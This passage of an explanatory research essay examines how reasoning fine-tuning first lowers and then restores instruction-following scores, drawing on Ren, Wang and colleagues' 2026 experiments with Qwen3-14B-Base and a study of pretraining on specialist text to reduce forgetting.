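Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the opposite effect after a short run. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long reasoning written by Qwen3-32B, keeping only answers that reached the correct result. After one pass through the data, the IFEval score fell from 64.2 to 40.5 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but only to 54.3 at 5 × 10⁻⁵.

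This is apparently because the lower learning rate had left the model at an earlier stage of the same process. When Ren and colleagues continued training at the higher rate for eight passes, many scores fell and then recovered, often to above their starting level. IFEval ended at 68.9, and the programming test LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5 to 55.1, although the model had trained only on mathematics.

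We can put the runs on one scale by multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps. With Adam, this is roughly how far a weight moves if every gradient pushes it in the same direction. It ignores the gradual reduction of the learning rate during training:

| Training | Learning rate × steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64.2 |
| One pass at 10⁻⁵ | 0.0008 | 40.5 |
| Two passes at 10⁻⁵ | 0.0016 | 41.6 |
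| One pass at 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.004 | 54.3 |
| Eight passes at 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.032 | 68.9 |

The scores form a single dip and recovery, with the two lower-rate runs near the bottom. Five points from one model can't confirm this pattern, but it would resolve the apparent contradiction. On the same scale, the complete low-rate runs on MedCalc reach about 0.013, sixteen times as far as Ren and colleagues' first pass at 10⁻⁵, because they took many more steps than the 80 in that pass.

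The starting models also differ. Ren and colleagues used a base model that hadn't been instruction-tuned, so training on a capable assistant's answers could improve how it follows instructions. The MedCalc models already followed instructions well, so that ability had more room to decline. Twenty passes over calculations in one format would also do little to restore it.

The model's responses grew much longer early in training and then shortened again, and scores tended to be lowest when responses were longest. This suggests that when scores dipped, the model had begun to imitate long reasoning but had not yet learned to end its responses. An ability that returns without any training on it can't have been destroyed, so a test taken when scores were lowest would greatly overstate the permanent damage.

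Recovery depended on the training answers. With lower-quality mathematics solutions from NuminaMath, the IFEval score ended at 52.8 and the LiveCodeBench score at 20.4, both well below where they started. When Ren and colleagues removed the long reasoning from the Qwen3-32B answers and kept only the final explanations, the IFEval score rose to 71.7. Training with the long reasoning also made the model less likely to resist harmful requests, and this ability did not recover. The decline was much smaller without the long reasoning.

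Repeating answers wasn't especially harmful in these experiments. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes over 2,500 examples with one pass over 20,000, using the same batch size and number of steps. The model trained on repeated examples scored higher on IFEval (63.4 versus 59.8) and also learned more mathematics. This fits poorly with the idea that fixed references become more damaging as the model moves away from them. It fits somewhat better with the idea that unlikely tokens cause the damage, because the model keeps meeting such tokens in new outside answers, while repeated answers become familiar. But the single-pass model may have been at an earlier point in its recovery.

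Much more aggressive training, with 16 passes over the data at a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁴, caused a second decline. Most scores fell, including those in mathematics, and responses became longer again. A long run can therefore include an early decline that reverses and a later one caused by overfitting, so a comparison between two finished models depends on when each one stopped training.

### Making the text familiar before fine-tuning

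Another way to test the role of unlikely targets is to keep the fine-tuning text the same and make it more likely before fine-tuning starts. In March 2026, researchers did this by pretraining 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of general text, with up to 5% of the tokens replaced by specialist text on chemistry, symbolic music or mathematical proofs. They then fine-tuned every model on the same specialist text.

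Before fine-tuning, the models pretrained with and without specialist text were about equally good at predicting general text. Those pretrained without it started fine-tuning with a higher loss on the specialist subject, needed more aggressive optimization and became worse at predicting general text. For chemistry, the models pretrained on more of the specialist text ended with a lower loss on both specialist and general text.

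This supports a link between unfamiliar targets and forgetting, because the fine-tuning text was identical and only the model's familiarity with it differed. But a model with a higher starting loss also has more to learn. The researchers chose the learning rate and stopping point that gave the lowest specialist loss, so the models less familiar with the text could have trained at higher learning rates and for longer. Mixing the two kinds of text may also have taught the models to represent both without interference, which would protect general knowledge even if gradient size made no difference.
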